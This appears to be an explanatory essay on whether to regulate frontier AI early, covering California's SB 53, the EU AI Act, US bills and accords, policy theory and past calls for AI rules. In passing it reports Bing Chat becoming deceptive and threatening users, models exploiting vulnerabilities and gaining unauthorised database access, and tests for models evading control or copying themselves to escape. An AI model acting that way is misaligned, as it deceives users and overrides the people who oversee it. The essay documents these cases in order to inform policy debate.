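# Early warnings and early rules: the case for regulating frontier AI in advance, and the record of insiders who warned about unregulated technology

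## What was asked for, who gave the warnings, and what the law now requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, which in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For years, some of the researchers, executives and employees closest to the work have asked governments to regulate it early, before the models become much more capable, and a few gave up jobs or money to say so. Others have answered that rules written too soon would fit the technology badly and hold back something useful. Scientists and employees also warned about earlier technologies that no rule yet covered, and the outcomes of many of those cases are now clear.

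### How companies build frontier models, and why outsiders see little

A frontier model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. During training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, code and images, and changes the weights slightly after each guess so that later guesses improve. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score on a task. Nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

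California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. (The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.) A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need a little under four months. The number of operations is only a rough measure of a model's ability, since better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. The California legislature ordered a yearly review of the definition, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

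Staff test a model before release and often during training. They try to get it to help with a biological weapon, break into a computer system, or evade its developer's controls. How much they learn depends on their access to the model. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for company staff from the testing organisation METR, list the kinds of access that a European code of practice recommends: the model's internal signals, its written-out reasoning, a version with minimal safeguards, and at least twenty working days before release. The version with minimal safeguards matters because a tester who has only the finished product may get refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who gets round the safeguards.

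An outsider has none of this unless the company grants it. Companies guard the weights, because whoever has the weights has the model. They also employ much of the relevant expertise, as Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors point out in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained in a letter to the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. That is too strong for released models, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The complaint is more accurate for unreleased models, because the duty to publish begins when a company makes a model available to somebody else. If only its own staff use the model,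 the company sends summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the statute exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

This arrangement matters most if there is a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or faster than the earlier trend suggested. Companies test and use their models before they sell them, so their staff will usually see a jump first. This is the main reason to listen to insiders, but it also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

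### What "early regulation" covers

Early regulation means binding rules that a government adopts before the harm they are meant to prevent has occurred on a large scale. A rule can still be early if smaller harms have already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) cites models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 addresses far larger harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control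 of its developer or user.

People who ask for early regulation want quite different things. The mildest proposal is a disclosure duty. A company may build and release what it likes, but it must publish or report certain facts about the model and its risks. SB 53 is mostly a law of this type. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also follow that framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But because developers write their own frameworks, they can reduce their risk of a fine by promising less.

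Mandatory testing goes further by requiring someone to examine the model before the company releases it, or even before its own staff use it. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside testers, but sets no minimum. The European code expects independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as earlier ones or safer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

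Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until an authority approves it, as with a new medicine. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up such a system for advanced models, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

A pause stops all developers from training or releasing models above some level, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The SAFE AI Act comes close to ordering one. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They also note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they call "a very, very long wait".

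A mistake does more harm under some of these forms than under others. A needless disclosure duty creates paperwork and may expose some commercial secrets, while a needless pause keeps a useful technology from everybody. But a disclosure duty doesn't stop a company that truthfully reports a danger and goes ahead anyway. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. ARI and its co-signatories want government-set standards and mandatory audits. Both camps face the risk that an early rule may entrench a bad policy and a late one may come after the damage.

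So calling people "for" or "against" regulation tells us little about them. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, describes long arguments over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with almost no discussion of what the bill would do.

### Three acts that go by the name of whistleblowing

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or researcher with direct knowledge of the work. A whistleblower, in the stricter sense, is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. That definition covers two different acts. News reports often use the word for any insider who speaks up, so much of what they call whistleblowing falls outside the stricter definition.

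The clearest case is a report that an employer has broken the law. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) or lose equity they had already earned. According to LawAI, lawyers for a group of current and former employees wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and alleged that the agreements violated securities laws and the commission's own rules. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

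An insider may also report a regulatory gap, meaning a danger that no existing rule forbids. In a hypothetical from LawAI, a company's safety tests show that a model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. If the release broke no rule, the employee has no violation to report, and California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of violations. SB 53 has since closed part of the gap for some employees of frontier developers.

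Public dissent is an insider's open criticism or resignation that discloses no hidden fact. In the OpenAI dispute, for example, members of the same group also published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". They wanted companies to change how they treat critics, and they did not have to leak anything to write the letter. Such dissent can still have consequences for the insider. By LawAI's reading, OpenAI's exit terms would have barred former employees from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of publicly known facts.

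People who do any of these things may face retaliation, meaning dismissal, harassment, legal threats or loss of pay imposed for raising a concern. How far the law protects them depends heavily on which of the three they did, and so does the weight outsiders should give to what they say. Investigators can check an alleged breach against the text of a rule. A report of danger rests on test results and a judgement about how likely the harm is, and honest experts may interpret the same results differently. Dissent gives outsiders an insider's opinion. Giving up a large sum to voice it is good evidence of the insider's sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong.

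A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that later knowledge shows to be absent or negligible. A missed warning is a sound one that nobody acted on in time. A warning that people heeded is neither, though it can look like a false alarm afterwards because the harm never came.

### The law in December 2026

Binding law on frontier AI exists in the European Union and a few American states, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law. California was the first state to act, when its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Besides its duties to publish, SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year, face penalties of up to $1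 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Kodama and Chen describe as similar but with a 72-hour limit for incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The EU AI Act's safety requirements for the most advanced models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of the most advanced models must deal with risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss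 of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives later dates, December 2027 and August 2028, for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems.

The US federal government has an agreement in place of a statute. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls it "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force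 agreed on the first deadlines, with outside safety auditors due by the end of the month and control standards and board reviews due in January.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, as reported in July, set out uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so a weak federal statute that overrode it could leave the state with less binding law than it has now.

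### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether early rules for frontier AI are wise depends partly on values and partly on facts, and the facts come from very different kinds of sources. A single case can prove that something happened, but not how common it is. A statute shows what protection the law offers, but only a record of disputes can show whether anyone gets it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
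|---|---|
| Theory | Under what assumptions does it make sense to act before a danger is proven? |
| Public record of calls for AI rules | Who asked for what, when, and what followed? |
| Case reports from AI companies | What did insiders allege, how did the companies answer, and what became of both? |
| Case reports from other technologies | How did earlier warnings from scientists and employees turn out? |
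| Collections of past warnings | How often was the alarm right? |
| Statistics, experiments and surveys on whistleblowers | Who speaks up, and how often does retaliation follow? |
| Legal texts | Which warnings does the law protect? |
| Studies of early and late rules | What did rules achieve, and at what cost, when they came before the harm or after it? |

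## Theory: the arguments for acting before the danger is proven, and against

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what writers on technology now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Supporters of early AI rules usually stress the second half of the dilemma, that a mature technology is hard to change, while opponents stress the first, that little is known at the start.

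A technology becomes hard to change because other things come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Financial interests also make change harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that an innovation's benefits tend to come at once and go to particular firms and customers, while its harms tend to come later and fall on the public. By the time the harms are visible, those who benefit from the technology have a lot to lose and defend it.

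Liebert and Schmidt also complain that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". For frontier AI, the answer depends on the model. The early stage is over for models that companies already sell and other businesses build on. But much of the proposed law is about future models. An official analysis of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The phrase is quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article by three law professors in Hong Kong. Lawmakers face the full dilemma with such models because nobody can study them yet.

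Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than restricting every new technology while governments still can. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and recommended keeping several technical options open even at some loss of efficiency. The warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train frontier models show most of these signs. Still, Liebert and Schmidt think that anyone who took these criteria seriously might end up developing no new technologies at all. The same test applies to laws, since a rule that a regulator can amend in a month has a lower control cost than a statute that takes a legislature years to revise.

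### From the dilemma to early AI rules

The dilemma on its own doesn't favour early rules over late ones. Supporters of early rules for frontier AI add four claims: its abilities may improve suddenly, lawmaking is slow, some harms cannot be undone, and competing companies cannot slow down alone.

**Abilities may jump.** *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from the parts. Such systems can change abruptly, as when steadily cooling water freezes. As developers add data, computing power and size, a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast fairly well. They are less able to predict what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had much the same structure as earlier models but was larger,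 and it could pick up a new task from a few examples. If an ability that helps someone build a weapon arrives in the same way, a legislature that starts drafting afterwards will be late.

Some of this suddenness may come from the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%. Anyone tracking the individual steps would have seen a gradual improvement. Kolt and colleagues write only that abilities "can appear to emerge suddenly".

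This objection is less reassuring than it seems, because a person who wants to build a weapon also has to complete all ten steps. A smooth curve helps regulators only if they know which steps to measure and can get the measurements, and companies hold most of the test results for unreleased models. But these concerns mainly support measuring abilities. If nobody can predict which ability will come next, lawmakers who restrict a particular one in advance may easily pick the wrong one.

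**Lawmaking is slow.** Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The SAFE AI Act, for example, is still a draft, and its 18-month delay has not begun.

But slow law has often been good enough. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, experience since the 1970s refutes the bleakest reading of Collingridge. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before the government began to clean them up, but the controls then largely caught up. People who want controls often lose the first political fights and win later ones, because the harm grows more obvious and engineers find cheaper remedies. New technologies also tend to do damage in familiar ways. Regulators may not understand a new factory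 process, but they already understand the smoke it produces, since innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Even nuclear power and aviation, where accidents have complicated causes, became much safer than many people feared, because engineers built in layers of backup and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the plants and aircraft.

The same article, though, counts catching up as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime. It also finds that risks have been hard to manage where the causal mechanism is new, where the danger depends heavily on how people respond, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. Frontier AI fits all three descriptions better than car exhaust does. But only a few companies with very large facilities can train a frontier model, which makes the technology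 easier to control, as with nuclear power. That advantage would shrink if someone stole or published the weights, because a copied model can run in many places.

Slow lawmaking is also a reason for caution about early rules, since a legislature that takes years to pass a law may take years to repair it. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive rules may lock early assumptions into law. Kolt and colleagues recommend broad standards that regulators can interpret as they learn, with built-in ways to amend them. The EU AI Act includes some ways to amend its rules, although the Act itself would be difficult to change. Flexible rules can also be short-lived. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left much to the discretion of federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

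**Some harms cannot be undone.** This claim underlies the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, adopts a weak version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a strong version, whoever wants to do something risky must first prove that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how large this risk is, but their argument requires only that the risk of extinction be above zero.

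A precautionary principle that forbids any non-zero risk of catastrophe could forbid both building a powerful technology and holding it back, because nobody can show that either risk is exactly zero. If AI would have helped to stop a pandemic, for example, a rule that delayed it could cause deaths. The Rio Declaration's version avoids this problem by asking for cost-effective measures, but then somebody has to estimate costs and benefits, which the principle seemed to make unnecessary.

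Kolt and colleagues offer a more selective version, which would relax the usual demand for evidence where a danger could spread quickly through connected systems. In such cases, they argue, the harms of delay are "often multiplicative" while the burdens of early action are "often linear and additive". If damage doubles every week, waiting four weeks makes it 16 times as large, while four weeks of unnecessary safeguards cost only about four times as much as one week. Their main analogy is a pandemic, where closing borders does the most good before anyone has complete information and may do little later.

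The pandemic analogy can help identify where AI might be dangerous, but it doesn't measure the risk, and the article leaves applying the idea to specific cases for future work. An AI system in a closed environment probably poses less danger of this kind than one connected to power grids or financial markets. The benefits of AI may also multiply. If a rule delays a tool that speeds up research, it also delays the discoveries that research would have led to, so the losses from acting early may not be linear either.

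**Companies in a race cannot slow down alone.** A company that takes longer to test its models may lose the market to one that doesn't. Self-interest still gives companies some reason to be careful, because a disaster would ruin the careless company too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine how much caution self-interest produces. In the model, companies race to bring a valuable AI system to market and tend to copy strategies that have worked for others. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

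Suppose that a careless company works 1.5 times as fast, that the prize is large compared with the cost of safety work, and that there is no effective regulator. In the model, two competitors would earn more in total by both being careful once the risk of disaster exceeded about 33%, but competition would favour carelessness until the risk exceeded about 78%. Between those figures, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but competition keeps them from doing so. The 33% threshold is based only on the companies' own earnings. If a disaster would also hurt other people, society should want care at much lower levels of risk.

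The model also supports an argument against regulation. When the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, a regulator who forces everyone to be careful slows useful work for little benefit. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation, and note that both the risk and the gain in speed are highly uncertain early on, as Collingridge would have expected. They find that a "regulatory market" handles this uncertainty better than direct government regulation. In this market, the government sets safety targets and requires each company to hire a licensed private regulator.

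If the government pays those regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator that deters its clients from unsafe behaviour earns nothing. The market works better if the government always pays, except when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. All of this assumes a single government strong enough to make every competitor take part.

### What a late rule can still prevent

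The following example uses invented numbers. A government can adopt a rule now or wait until it learns whether a danger is real. The rule costs C. The danger is real with probability p and, if real, would cause a loss L. The rule averts a share e of the loss if adopted now, and a share w if adopted after waiting.

If the government acts now, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1−e)L. If it waits, it pays C only if the danger proves real, so its expected cost is pC + p(1−w)L. Acting now is cheaper when

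(1−p)C < p(e−w)L.

The left side is the expected waste from regulating a danger that turns out not to exist. The right side is the expected extra loss from regulating late instead of early.

Let C = 10, L = 1,000, p = 0.05 and e = 0.6. The expected waste is then 9.5, and the expected total cost of acting now is 30.

| Share of the loss that a late rule averts (w) | Expected extra loss prevented by acting now | Expected total cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
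|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 45.5 | Act now, clearly |
| 0.4 | 10 | 30.5 | Act now, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25.5 | Wait |

The danger is equally likely and large in all three rows. Only the usefulness of a late rule changes, and that is enough to reverse the answer. The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of lawmaking and the possibility of a capability jump. Two people may agree that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about regulation because only one of them expects to have time to respond.

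By this formula, acting now is better if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above about 2% when w is 0.1, or above about 9% when w is 0.5. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely, so the calculation is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it.

The formula leaves out several important things. Lawmakers may restrict the wrong ability, in which case e could be close to zero, and they are more likely to make that mistake while they know little. The cost of a rule should also include the benefits that people forgo, such as a medicine that arrives later. If these raise C from 10 to 50, acting now is the worse choice in this example even if a late rule would avert nothing. The formula also includes C only once, although a rule that is hard to repeal may go on costing money long after everyone has learned that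 the danger was not real.

The example assumes that a government that waits will learn whether the danger is real while it can still prevent some of the harm. If the first clear proof is the catastrophe itself, w is close to zero and the case for acting early is much stronger.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Many opponents of early restrictions reply that governments shouldn't act on guesses about p. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view in order to criticise it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer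 systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the more qualified position that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

A good argument supports these statements. A government that acts on forecasts nobody can check cannot tell a good forecaster from a bad one, and the people harmed by its mistakes cannot prove that they were mistakes. If it treats every vivid possibility as reason enough to restrict something, it will restrict a great deal.

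Casper and colleagues answer that governments can't count on getting the evidence by waiting for it. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became deceptive and threatened them. Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers even advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent may use the documents in court. A record without accidents can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. If lawmakers demand strong proof before even requiring companies to disclose what they know, they may never get that proof.

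The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models (even unreleased ones), independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these in February 2025, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since put several of the others into state law.

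The worked example shows why a low-cost process rule can appeal even to someone who would rather wait. In the middle row, a late rule averts 40% of the loss, and the expected cost of waiting is 30.5, compared with 30 for imposing the main rule now. If a reporting duty that costs 1 gives the government enough warning to avert 50% instead, the expected cost of waiting for better evidence falls to 26.5, including the duty, which is less than the cost of acting now.

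That depends on the reports being useful and the duty being inexpensive to meet. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but they don't measure the costs, and meeting fifteen duties costs more than meeting one. They reply that large developers had already promised to do many of these things, including risk assessments. That is a fair answer for OpenAI or Google, but a weaker one for a smaller company that made no such promise. Opponents also worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and it is hard to see why a democracy should protect itself from information. But the reports may also fail to settle the matter, because they can show that a model gives dangerous help in a test without showing how likely anyone is to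 use it for mass murder.

Casper and colleagues' argument about motives is weaker. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. (A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.) Readers should know about such ties, but they don't make an argument false. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, so they don't show how often a demand for more evidence was reasonable.

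The two camps are fairly close on lighter measures. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, although by Casper and colleagues' account they didn't say what part regulators should play. The camps disagree mainly about burdensome substantive rules, such as bans on releasing certain models. Kolt and colleagues suggest a middle course for these rules, in which regulators act on evidence that is incomplete but concrete, requiring less than proof but much more than a nonzero risk. For example, regulators might tighten a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for a full study of how probable the harm is.

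### Regulatory capture

All of this assumes the government would use its new powers in the public interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the industry it is meant to restrain. Each firm has much at stake in the details of a rule, while each member of the public has very little, so the firms work harder to shape it. As Carvão and colleagues explain, this regulatory capture can happen without bribery, since regulators may depend on the industry's expertise or expect to work for it later.

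Early AI rules look especially exposed to this. The less a government knows, the more it has to learn from the companies, and expensive requirements can protect large firms from smaller competitors who can't afford to comply. Lawmakers can reduce that protection by exempting small firms, as SB 53 does when it keeps its heaviest duties for large developers, but the government still depends on the companies' knowledge.

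American agencies invite anyone to comment on proposals before they act, and companies could in theory use this process to capture regulators by swamping them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and the sources they cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to control what regulators know.

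The word "alone" matters because counting citations doesn't show who persuaded whom, and companies can influence rules outside public comments by lobbying legislators and funding research. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work on federal rules in general, by Susan Yackee and others, which found that businesses and other well-funded commenters had disproportionate influence on the final text. So the study weakens only one version of the capture objection.

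Waiting doesn't remove the risk of capture either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimates, and the fleet takes too many. An AI company that would try to weaken an early rule would presumably also try to persuade officials that they don't need one yet. And if Collingridge was right about entrenchment, the company will have more money and more dependent customers by the time the government acts. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to delay a rule, though it is a good reason to care about who drafts the rule and who can check it.

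### Competition with China

American opponents of early rules often argue that restrictions at home would let China take the lead. Carvão and colleagues describe a political debate that treats AI as a winner-takes-all race, in which caution can look unpatriotic. Druzin and colleagues say that strong models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba intensified the competition.

This objection is serious because a national rule can slow the companies that obey it without stopping anyone else from building the same dangerous system. In the worked example, the rule would then avert a smaller share of the loss, and its downsides would grow because the country would also give up economic and military advantages. Companies may also move their work to places with weaker rules. The regulatory-market model doesn't cover this case, since it has one government with power over all the competitors.

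The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A duty to report test results takes some staff time and is unlikely to decide a race between countries, whereas a long pause might. China also has AI rules of its own. In early 2025 Casper and colleagues listed three sets of binding Chinese regulations on algorithms and generated content, and reported that China required model registration, which the United States did not. Those rules make it harder to argue that any American rule would mean conceding the race, though they don't show that China would accept limits on its most advanced systems.

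The natural solution for the more burdensome rules is an agreement that binds both countries. Druzin and colleagues believe international law already requires states to act against the risk of extinction, but say no legal framework exists for doing so. Until one does, a government considering a pause has to ask what its rivals would do in the meantime, and whether it could find out.

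## The public record: calls for AI rules set against what followed

People have called for regulating advanced AI before it does serious harm since at least 2017. They did so in speeches, open letters and testimony, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what governments and companies did next. Their predictions are harder to check because few included dates.

### The calls, 2017 to 2025

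In July 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation. He wanted governments to regulate it proactively because he thought that waiting to react would leave it too late. He proposed an agency that would study the technology first and write rules once it understood the problem. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, objected to regulating before anybody knew what they were dealing with. Musk gave no date for the danger, so no later event could prove the warning wrong. The US government announced its first institute for testing advanced models in November 2023, more than six years later.

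In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, to allow time to develop shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No major lab announced a pause, no government ordered one, and in July Musk launched a new AI company, xAI. Someone who wants every lab to stop may still prefer to compete once it is clear that none will, so the launch was not necessarily hypocritical, though it looks that way. No disaster occurred during the six months, but the letter contained no prediction that one would.

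Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. It would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, put much of this into a framework that September, but Congress did not enact it. The text from Blumenthal's office would have required companies that develop models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent body, and would have made their licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reports.

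Two weeks after the hearing, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no rule and gave no probability or date, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that leaders of the field were worried, but weak evidence for any particular bill.

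In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for such a bill. It gave three reasons to single out the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. The 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted official processes for setting safety standards, and registration, reporting and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see what companies were doing. They also wanted enforcement, possibly through licences to release or develop models. They thought the models of 2023 did not yet pose severe risks to public safety, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. California has since adopted much of the reporting and whistleblower protection they described, but no American law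 requires a licence to release or develop models.

Anthropic was more willing to give dates. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025, within that period, the company put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model gave meaningful help with biological weapons. It had not established that the model did so.

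In *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It wanted a narrow law requiring companies to publish safety policies, with some check that they followed them. By the end of April 2026, when the eighteen months ran out, California and New York had passed laws of roughly this type, but Congress had not. That same month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. The warning was well timed, though Anthropic had some control over the timing because it built the model.

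The broadest demand came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The statement noted that leading companies aimed to build such AI in the coming decade. It did not explain how scientists could reach a consensus about systems that nobody was allowed to build, or how anyone would establish that they had reached one. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

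### What opponents said

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn these calls into American law. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

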